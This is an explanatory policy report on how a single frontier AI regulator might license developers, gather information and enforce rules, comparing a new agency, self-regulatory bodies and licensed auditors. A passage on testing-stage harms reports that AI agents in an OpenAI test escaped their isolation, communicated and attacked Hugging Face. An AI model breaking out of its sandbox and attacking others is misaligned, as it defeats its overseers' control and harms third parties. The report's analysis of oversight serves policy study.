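# Designing a Single Regulator for Frontier AI: Licensing, Data Collection and Enforcement

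## What a frontier AI regulator would do, and what exists now

A frontier AI regulator would be a public body dedicated to licensing the few companies that build the most capable AI models, collecting information from them and enforcing rules on them. At the start of December 2026, none of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had one. They had testing institutes, disclosure laws and voluntary promises, many of them very new. Politicians and researchers had been arguing over a licensing proposal since 2023.

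An AI model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training, in which computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the program does well on a huge body of data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of calculation used in training as a stand-in. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take a little under four months. Few organisations can pay for that much computing. Estimates made in 2026 put the leading group at roughly five companies, and House Democrats wrote to five frontier developers asking them to report safety incidents to Congress, according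 to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

### Why a handful of firms is an unusual problem

Most regulators oversee many businesses. A food inspector who has seen a thousand kitchens knows what a normal one looks like, and closing a bad one leaves diners with plenty of others. A regulator of five AI companies would have no such baseline. Its officials could get to know each company closely, which is an advantage, but they would depend on those same companies for most of their information. Withdrawing a company's licence would also affect every business and government department that relied on its models, so the regulator would find this threat harder to carry out than its formal powers suggest.

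The firms also have much more money than the public bodies that study them. The US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). New York's new AI law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each of them takes in at least about fifty times the US centre's budget.

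Product-safety law usually begins at the point of sale, but AI systems can cause harm during testing, before any customer is involved. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, a British parliamentary committee concluded that safeguards must apply while companies are developing systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also heard that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

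### Licences, information and sanctions

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority that grants a licence can attach continuing duties to it, called conditions, and can change, suspend or withdraw it. Information-gathering covers whatever the authority can require a company to hand over or let officials inspect. Enforcement is what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

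Driving shows how much licensing, data collection and enforcement depend on each other. The state forbids people to drive on public roads without a licence and grants one to those who pass a test. Cameras and police patrols then supply information about how they drive, and fines, penalty points and bans enforce the rules. Without the cameras and patrols, the licence would show only how somebody drove on the day of the test, and officials would have no grounds to take it away, however badly that person drove later. Without the fines, points and bans, the state could record speeding but not punish it. Without the licence, the police could still fine a dangerous driver, but nobody would have checked the driver before the first trip, and the state would have no licence to withdraw.

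Driving examiners know what safe driving looks like, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. The British committee put missing definitions of unacceptable harm first in its list of gaps in UK safeguards. A licence for a frontier developer would therefore have to rely less on a single entry test and more on conditions and continuing supervision, in which officials ask questions and judge the answers. This would make the regulator even more dependent on a flow of information than road authorities are.

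### Where the licensing idea came from

The idea gained wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He recommended a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early argument. It cited three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop misuse once a model is in public hands, and models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties so that governments could see what developers were doing, and ways to ensure compliance. It discussed licences as one way to ensure compliance, and a stronger step than industry self-regulation. Its many co-authors included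 staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies that would need the licences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would concentrate the market in a few companies, and that the falling cost of training would make the system impossible to enforce. The cost objection is strongest against a regime that tries to cover every model with a given capability indefinitely. It is weaker against one that covers only the companies at the frontier as it advances, though such a regime would stop covering dangerous capabilities once they were no longer at the frontier.

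In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. Congress never enacted it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but not to obtain a license. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

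Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms, but the government has not introduced such a bill.

### What exists in December 2026

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have moved furthest towards binding rules. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, a payments-industry news site. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the annual independent audits in Illinois begin only in 2028. The federal body closest to the subject is the former US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that it was renamed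 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Jurisdiction | Body | Legal powers over frontier developers | Can it refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | None of its own; it tests models by agreement | No |
| California | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; the Attorney General enforces | Developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | No |
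| New York | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) | From January 2027, developers must register, publish safety frameworks and model reports, and report incidents; the state can fine them | No |
| Illinois | Independent auditors, from 2028 | From 2027, duties similar to California's, with compliance audits to follow | No |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | Not in advance; the Commission can order a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |
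| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | None; it tests models by agreement | No |

The last column matters most for licensing, and every answer in it is no or a qualified no. The EU comes closest to licensing. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the Commission and manage serious risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. But a developer needs no approval before it trains or releases a model, and the Commission's power depends on the model being on the EU market.

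New York has the clearest beginnings of a regulator. DIGIT, a new office, will implement the state's RAISE Act and oversee large developers, which have until 1 January 2027 to register on the state's portal. The Paypers reports that the state may act against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and give DIGIT independent help in reviewing the safety frameworks that companies submit. Registration is mandatory, but it falls well short of licensing because nothing in the reported scheme lets DIGIT refuse a registration or attach conditions to it.

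In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that lawmakers should start by mandating transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but a weaker one against licensing, since a regulator can change licence conditions without waiting for a new law.

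The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee it. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that he described the accord as "morally binding". It has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord itself.

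The US government does license one part of the industry, the export of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department has full power to refuse a licence. Its record suggests that requiring a licence is not enough protection by itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. It also cites a New York Times investigation which found that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to the Chinese military's suppliers.

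### The United States after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The day after the elections, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation now looked much more likely.

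Federal AI legislation is perhaps more likely than before, but it would still be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and Democrats will be about four short. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, about 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that Trump's existing measures also survive the election, including a June executive order on a voluntary framework with frontier developers.

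Democrats do not agree on licensing either. National Law Review describes proposals that range from federal technical standards to a bank-style charter for AI firms, which would amount to a licence. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours enforceable standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers that she wrote with a Republican. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against even a temporary select panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. A permanent new agency would presumably meet the same resistance.

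From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas and hold hearings on safety incidents and model testing. This will be the earliest change, and it will let Congress learn a good deal about the five companies. But the companies will hold no licence that could be suspended if Congress objects to what it learns.

### The United Kingdom's unwritten bill

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan's (2026) statement to Parliament on 12 October. But it has no statutory power to obtain models for testing, so its access depends on the goodwill of others. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US from frontier models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing such models,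 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting essential services. The amendment leaves detail to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

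Two commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches, though neither describes a licence. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She says a developer would be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece that followed the Commons debate, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Both writers are arguing a case, and Miller's company, HelmGuard, has an interest in businesses monitoring their agents.

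The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A week later, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

Pressure for a separate law is growing in Parliament. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in UK safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop unsafe work. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact"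 (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Neither the Associated Press nor the ITPro report of his session with the MPs mentions a frontier AI bill.

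## Choosing between one new body and the alternatives

A government that wants to oversee frontier developers must first decide whether to create a new public body. It could instead add powers to an existing agency, leave AI to the regulators of the industries that use it, let developers write and enforce their own rules under public supervision, or license private auditors to inspect them. Every option requires somebody to write rules, test models, inspect companies, punish breaches and hear appeals, and the options differ mainly in who does each of these jobs.

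### A new agency

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Export controls are meant to limit foreign access to technology, so they provide no general test of whether a model is safe to release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, treat the episode as another in a long series of shortcuts. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch old laws to cover new industries, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts that make every later change slower. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency.

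Their agency would also promote competition and protect personal data, because AI companies train on web data, run on cloud computers and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), would add universal access to communications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026). An agency with that many duties could end up with a small, neglected frontier AI team, so their arguments support a new agency better than they support one dedicated to frontier AI.

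Developers might also gain from an agency. Reed Hundt (2026), who chaired the FCC in the 1990s, argues in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* that companies investing tens of billions of dollars need to be able to predict what the government will do. He wants the labs to have an expert agency to work with that reports to Congress, the president and the public.

In August 2026, Oliver Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposed a narrower body for Britain, which would regulate only the largest models. Suppose the government wants models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It can make one request to the developers, who can change the models, instead of thousands of requests to the businesses that build on them, which mostly cannot. Ritchie compares this to road safety, where the law has rules for drivers and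 separate rules about seatbelts for manufacturers. His regulator would enforce promises that most frontier companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including a promise to test models before release.

Most of these companies are foreign, which weakens any British regulator. Ritchie concedes that banning an American model in Britain would not keep out a virus made with it. But he argues that a ban would keep out many other harms, such as chatbots that start sexual conversations with children, and that the power to refuse a model would give Britain something to bargain with.

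His argument is convincing on who should carry the duty. It is less helpful for deciding who should enforce it, since an existing agency or an industry body could also ask each developer once.

### An existing agency with added powers

Adding powers to an existing agency looks like the quickest way to get a single regulator, but several US candidates have weaknesses. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) assessed them as possible supervisors of an industry body. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long experience of supervising private rule-makers, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission have political baggage and entrenched cultures. The Energy Department is not used to regulating, the Treasury lacks technical depth, and the Commerce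 Department tends to favour industry.

Thomas nevertheless chose Commerce, because it houses the testing centre now named CAISSI. He would separate the centre's model-testing staff from the department's standards institute and build a supervisor around them. OpenAI's policy paper also treats the centre as the core to build on. CAISSI has already worked with the developers, so it would not start from nothing.

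It would have to start from very little, though. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, so ten would use up the centre's current budget. New duties also don't reliably bring new money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls had bipartisan support, yet Congress did not fund the bureau properly to enforce them, and it was still using outdated computer systems.

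### Regulators of the industries that use AI

A government could also leave oversight to the bodies that already regulate banks, medicines or broadcasting, and have each deal with AI in its own field. Britain chose this approach. The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* compared four options and ranked a central AI regulator below its preferred option, in which existing regulators would have a duty to consider common AI principles, with central support and no new mandatory obligations for business. Ministers later wrote in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach. Their support is weak evidence that it works, since the approach placed no new duties on them.

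The better argument for relying on existing regulators is that the harm an AI system does depends on where people use it. The same model might draft a harmless email or a dangerous prescription, and a medicines regulator understands prescriptions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) defends the sector approach on these grounds but also lists its gaps: educational technology has no regulator, and misinformation crosses sector boundaries. The government had given existing regulators £10 million to build their AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. The Tony Blair Institute thought Britain might eventually need a new regulator for safety problems specific to frontier AI.

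In the US, the International Center for Law & Economics makes a related case for applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety. It argues that waiting is valuable because it lets lawmakers gather evidence before imposing costs they cannot reverse. The argument depends on early harms being small enough to learn from.

Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but he does not think rules on use are enough. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a system that regulates only use, the police would chase 10,000 cases while the developer had little or no duty to prevent more fraud.

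### What the British cost study measured

The UK government also commissioned Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which compared a central regulator and the existing regulators with a baseline in which Britain passed no new AI rules. The study mapped how regulation might affect companies and customers, then estimated how much revenue AI companies would lose through bans, compliance costs and investors' uncertainty, and how much they might gain if customers trusted AI more.

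In the first scenario, a new central regulator would apply rules like those in the EU's 2021 draft AI Act. It would ban some systems and require an external check of high-risk systems before launch. In the second, existing regulators would share the work with help from a coordinating function. Companies would assess their own systems, and regulators would impose restrictions according to context.

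Frontier Economics estimated that the central regulator could cost UK AI companies £3 billion more in lost revenue between 2023 and 2032 than the existing regulators would. The two scenarios also had different rules, so this gap can't be attributed solely to having one regulator instead of many. Most of the lost revenue came from banned products, and much of the gap would presumably have disappeared if the existing regulators had applied the same bans.

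The costs of the regulators themselves were close:

| | Central regulator | Existing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| One-off set-up cost | £38 million | None |
| Extra staff at the start | 500 | 458, from a 1.5% increase at 61 regulators |
| Yearly cost at about £100,000 per employee | About £50 million | About £46 million |

Several of the inputs were guesses. For example, Frontier Economics assumed that sector rules would create about half as much uncertainty for investors as central rules, partly because the people it interviewed expected existing regulators to explain themselves better. It interviewed seven AI businesses, held a workshop with seven AI firms, and spoke to one regulator and two experts. According to the annexes, the main report dates from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, although the government published it in March 2023.

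The study also put no total value on the harm that regulation would prevent, offering only illustrations. For example, if AI caused 1% of workplace discrimination in Britain and regulation made such discrimination 10% less likely, the benefit would be about £100 million. Without that total, the study cannot show which scenario is better for the country, and its authors warned against reading the numbers alone.

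The study's scope is a bigger problem for a frontier regulator. It modelled rules for AI across the whole economy, including more than 100,000 businesses that build AI for their own use. A licensing regime for five developers would cover almost none of those businesses. The staffing estimate is probably the most useful part, but it assumes pay far below what Thomas expects AI engineers to cost.

### A self-regulatory organisation

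Private bodies already regulate some American industries with the force of law. The best-known of these self-regulatory organisations (SROs) is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The industry funds FINRA, and membership is compulsory. FINRA drafts rules, submits them to the SEC for approval, examines member firms and disciplines those that break the rules. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. Twelve of FINRA's governors represent the public and ten come from the industry.

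Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO", and on 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own proposal. He told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes how Google's version would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of deploying a model in the US, which would make the scheme work much like a licence for each model.

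Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. No such body existed by December.

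Thomas's design is the most detailed. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto a candidate. The agency could also ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas included this power because he expects an SRO without outside pressure to write one set of rules and stop.

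Examiners from the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would audit every stage of a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would also test models that a company uses only internally. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as required extra testing, and the supervising agency would handle suspensions and large fines.

Thomas expects developers to want their rivals inspected. This is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than another, but less so when it would slow all of them down. The small number of companies makes the problem worse. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single one matters much to it. An AI SRO would have about five members, and its industry governors could easily become one delegate per company. The same five would also need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety.

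Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA builds on nearly a century of securities law and enforces statutes that Congress passed. No comparable body of law exists for frontier AI, so a self-regulatory organization would have to create much of the substance of its rules. They also cite Better Markets, a financial-reform group, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

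Nguyen and her co-authors, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but say its supporters have left five problems unresolved.

- **Independence.** Developers would be paying for their own evaluation, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.
- **National security.** The body would hold secrets that foreign spies want, and some of its findings would themselves be secret.
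- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent.** Companies currently decide what outside testers see, and most of the best testers work for companies.
- **Measurement.** No settled science exists for testing frontier models, and a result can go out of date when a developer changes the model.

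A new agency would also face the last two problems and much of the second. Industry funding threatens a regulator's independence. Thomas would reduce this risk by collecting the money from sellers of computing power instead of from developers. But Google is both, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that large technology companies are among Anthropic's biggest investors and suppliers. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by keeping all industry money out of defining what "safe" means, letting the industry fund shared testing tools, and giving the evaluations to separate public-interest institutions. They would also tie funding to model access in multiyear agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

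### Private auditors with a government licence

Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several private inspection bodies instead of the developers. Each body would have its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one body, or none. The chosen body would certify the developer and audit it every year. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the body withdrew its certificate.

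Ball wants several private bodies because he distrusts a monopoly on regulation. Competing bodies could try different methods, including audits by AI systems, and keep costs down. The danger is that developers would all choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a lax body's licence, which would strip the legal protection from every developer that body had certified. But in an industry of five companies, this could expose three or four of them to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. The private bodies would know that a commission would hesitate to do that, so the threat would deter them less.

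Ball's scheme also depends on developers fearing lawsuits enough to join. A developer that did not join could release any model without a certificate, so the scheme gives no one the power to stop a dangerous release. The legal protection also does not cover harm that a developer's own systems cause during internal use, so it would not have protected OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

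The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would combine legal duties for developers with independent audits. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department's testing centre would license "Independent Verification Organizations" to audit their compliance. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. The scheme is firmer than Ball's because the duties would apply whether or not a developer wanted a certificate. But the licences would still go to the auditors, and developers would need no permission to train or release a model.

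Who pays the auditor matters a great deal. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Auditors resemble credit-rating agencies even more closely than a self-regulatory organization (SRO) does, because a developer that can choose its auditor can also switch to a more lenient one.

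### Would a single regulator be too easy to capture?

Ball's main political objection is that a central regulator gives everybody a single body to lobby. The companies it oversees understand the technology better than its officials do, so the officials tend to defer to them. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and banks may also press the regulator to restrict products that threaten their incomes. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. Not all of this lobbying concerned AI, but Meta's spending alone was more than twice CAISSI's annual budget.

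A narrow mandate would reduce much of the pressure from other professions. If the law lets the regulator act only on severe risks from frontier models, lawyers cannot get it to require human review of every AI-written contract. Pressure from the developers is harder to remove, and neither alternative avoids this pressure, because an SRO would give developers seats on its board and competing auditors would depend on them for business. If a single agency were captured or incompetent, however, oversight of all five companies would fail at once, which is a good reason to let outside testers check its work.

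At a UK parliamentary evidence session, a committee member asked who a "super regulator" for AI would answer to. A public agency can at least answer directly to the legislature. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) or an auditor would answer to another agency first, so the public would have to work out which of the two had failed.

### Would it duplicate other regulators' work?

The Federal Trade Commission already polices deceptive claims about AI, and the Food and Drug Administration has guidance on AI in medical devices. The AI Now Institute points out that a new agency would need clear boundaries, and that existing agencies might have to coordinate with it or hand over some of their work.

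Ritchie's division between design and use settles most cases. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, the medical regulator should check its diagnoses, and the frontier regulator should check whether the underlying model can help someone make a weapon. Updates are harder to divide this way, because a developer might change the model to make it safer and accidentally make the diagnoses worse. The two regulators would therefore need a legal way to warn each other, but neither would have to repeat the other's tests.

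### Would it arrive too late?

Thomas says a new independent agency is the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The threat of a presidential veto adds to the difficulty. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a chance for lighter regulation.

Private forms of regulator have less of an advantage here than their supporters suggest. Thomas himself says that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) needs legislation before it can make membership compulsory and its rules binding. Until then, he proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and make government contracts conditional on following its standards. That could begin quickly, but a company willing to lose the contracts could leave the agreement.

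An SRO might not write rules faster either. Its experts might draft a rule sooner than officials would, but the supervising agency would still have to approve it, whereas a licensing agency could write a license condition itself. Ball's worry that government is slow to adopt new technology is more serious, because a regulator may need AI tools to keep up with AI companies.

### Can a public agency have an SRO's freedoms?

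Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator everything that makes a self-regulatory organization (SRO) attractive, including high pay, industry funding, faster rule-making and industry experts on its technical committees, but he argues that it never does. If he is right, an SRO is the only realistic way to get an expert American regulator.

He is right about the full package and about million-dollar salaries, but Congress has granted some parts of the package. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and pays its staff outside the normal civil-service scale. US law also treats a decision about one company's licence differently from a general rule, so a licensing agency would have less need for an exemption from rule-making procedure. His claim is also only about Congress, and Britain's Financial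 Conduct Authority is a public regulator funded by fees from the firms it oversees, whose employees are not civil servants.

Thomas's strongest argument is about pay. But Ball accepts that by most accounts the British and American testing institutes, both government bodies, hired capable experts. A regulator of five companies would need some very highly paid people, but probably not hundreds.

### How the five forms compare

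Every private scheme here also needs a public authority. Thomas's self-regulatory organization (SRO) has a supervising agency, Ball's auditors have a commission, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft relies on the Commerce Department. Delegation makes sense when there are thousands of firms and an agency cannot oversee them all itself. With only five firms, the government would be paying an agency to supervise a private overseer when the agency could oversee the firms directly.

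This favours direct public regulation of the developers, with sector regulators still responsible for how people use AI. Giving the new regulator its own powers, budget and staff matters more than whether it is built from CAISSI or from scratch. The scores below are judgements about a regime for roughly five developers.

| Form | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Legal force | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
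| New agency | Low: it needs a statute and a new staff | Medium: it can specialise, but public pay limits hiring | Medium: developers have no seats, but a president may be able to remove its leaders | High: it can refuse licences and punish breaches | High: one body answers to the legislature and the courts |
| Existing agency with added powers | Medium: some staff are in place, but new powers need a statute | Medium: CAISSI tests models, but on a tiny budget | Low to medium: it inherits its department's other aims | High: a statute can give it the same powers as a new agency | Medium: failures on AI can get lost among its other duties |
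| Sector regulators | High: the bodies and many of the laws exist | Low: they know their industries better than they know frontier models | Medium: developers would have to capture many bodies, but those bodies rely on them for information | Low: their powers mostly reach the users of AI | Low: dozens of bodies share the responsibility |
| Supervised SRO | Medium: it can start voluntarily, but binding rules need a statute | High: it can pay market salaries and borrow developers' staff | Low: about five companies would choose nearly half the board | Medium to high: its rules bind members, but its supervisor handles the gravest penalties | Medium: the public can reach it only through its supervisor |
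| Licensed private auditors | Medium: several can start at once, but government must license them first | Medium: they can pay well, but most experts work for developers | Low: developers may choose their auditor, and may pay it | Low: they can withhold a certificate but cannot stop a release | Low to medium: government can revoke an auditor's licence, but may hesitate to |

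## How an oil and gas regulator combines licences, data and sanctions

Britain's North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA) regulates a limited group of powerful companies, which produce offshore oil and gas or store carbon dioxide under the seabed. It licenses them, collects data from them and punishes breaches. Its record shows how these three powers support each other and where they fail, and some of the failures would be worse for a regulator of frontier AI.

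### From the Wood Review to the Energy Act

Until 2015 a government department licensed North Sea oil directly. Sir Ian Wood, who had built a large Scottish oil services company, reviewed this arrangement for ministers and reported in 2014. He thought the department had far too few people for the job. The easily extracted oil had gone, and hundreds of smaller fields depended on one another's pipelines and platforms, whose owners often couldn't agree on terms. He recommended a better-resourced regulator at arm's length from ministers. The NSTA's role, objectives and powers all go back to his review, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *North Sea Transition Authority (Oil and Gas Authority) Review 2025* (2026). The law requires such a review of the NSTA at least every three years.

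The *Energy Act 2016* gave the new regulator its main powers and became law on 12 May 2016 (government *Explanatory Notes*, 2016). The Act calls the regulator the Oil and Gas Authority, which is still its legal name. The first part of the Act, *The OGA*, moved licensing from ministers to a company whose staff are not civil servants. Ministers could transfer officials, property and legal obligations to the company, but they kept the power to make regulations. Its main duty is to maximise the economic recovery of petroleum. A separate regulator handles offshore safety.

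The NSTA therefore began with experienced staff and companies that already held licences. A frontier AI regulator could take staff from a testing institute such as AISI, but it would inherit no licences, so it would have to judge every developer for the first time and all at once.

### One field, from licence to plugged wells

When a company applied for an area of seabed in the 2022 licensing round, the NSTA checked whether it had the money and technical skill to do the work. A successful applicant received the right to search for petroleum there, drill for it and extract it. The licence came with standard terms, known as model clauses, and any further conditions the NSTA thought appropriate. The company also committed to a work programme, such as surveying the area or drilling a well by a certain date.

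According to the North Sea Transition Authority, operators with a licence still need separate authorisation before they work on a well or a pipeline. They must also keep to agreed limits on how much they produce and how much gas they burn off (flaring) or release unburnt (venting).

| Stage | What the company wants | What the NSTA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence award | The right to explore an area | Reject an applicant that lacks money or skill, or add conditions |
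| Exploration | Consent to drill, and sometimes more time | Withhold consent, or refuse to extend the licence if the company has not done the promised work |
| Development | Approval of its plan for the field and its pipelines | Refuse to approve the plan or authorise the pipelines |
| Production | Consent to produce, flare and vent | Set limits and challenge requests for higher ones |
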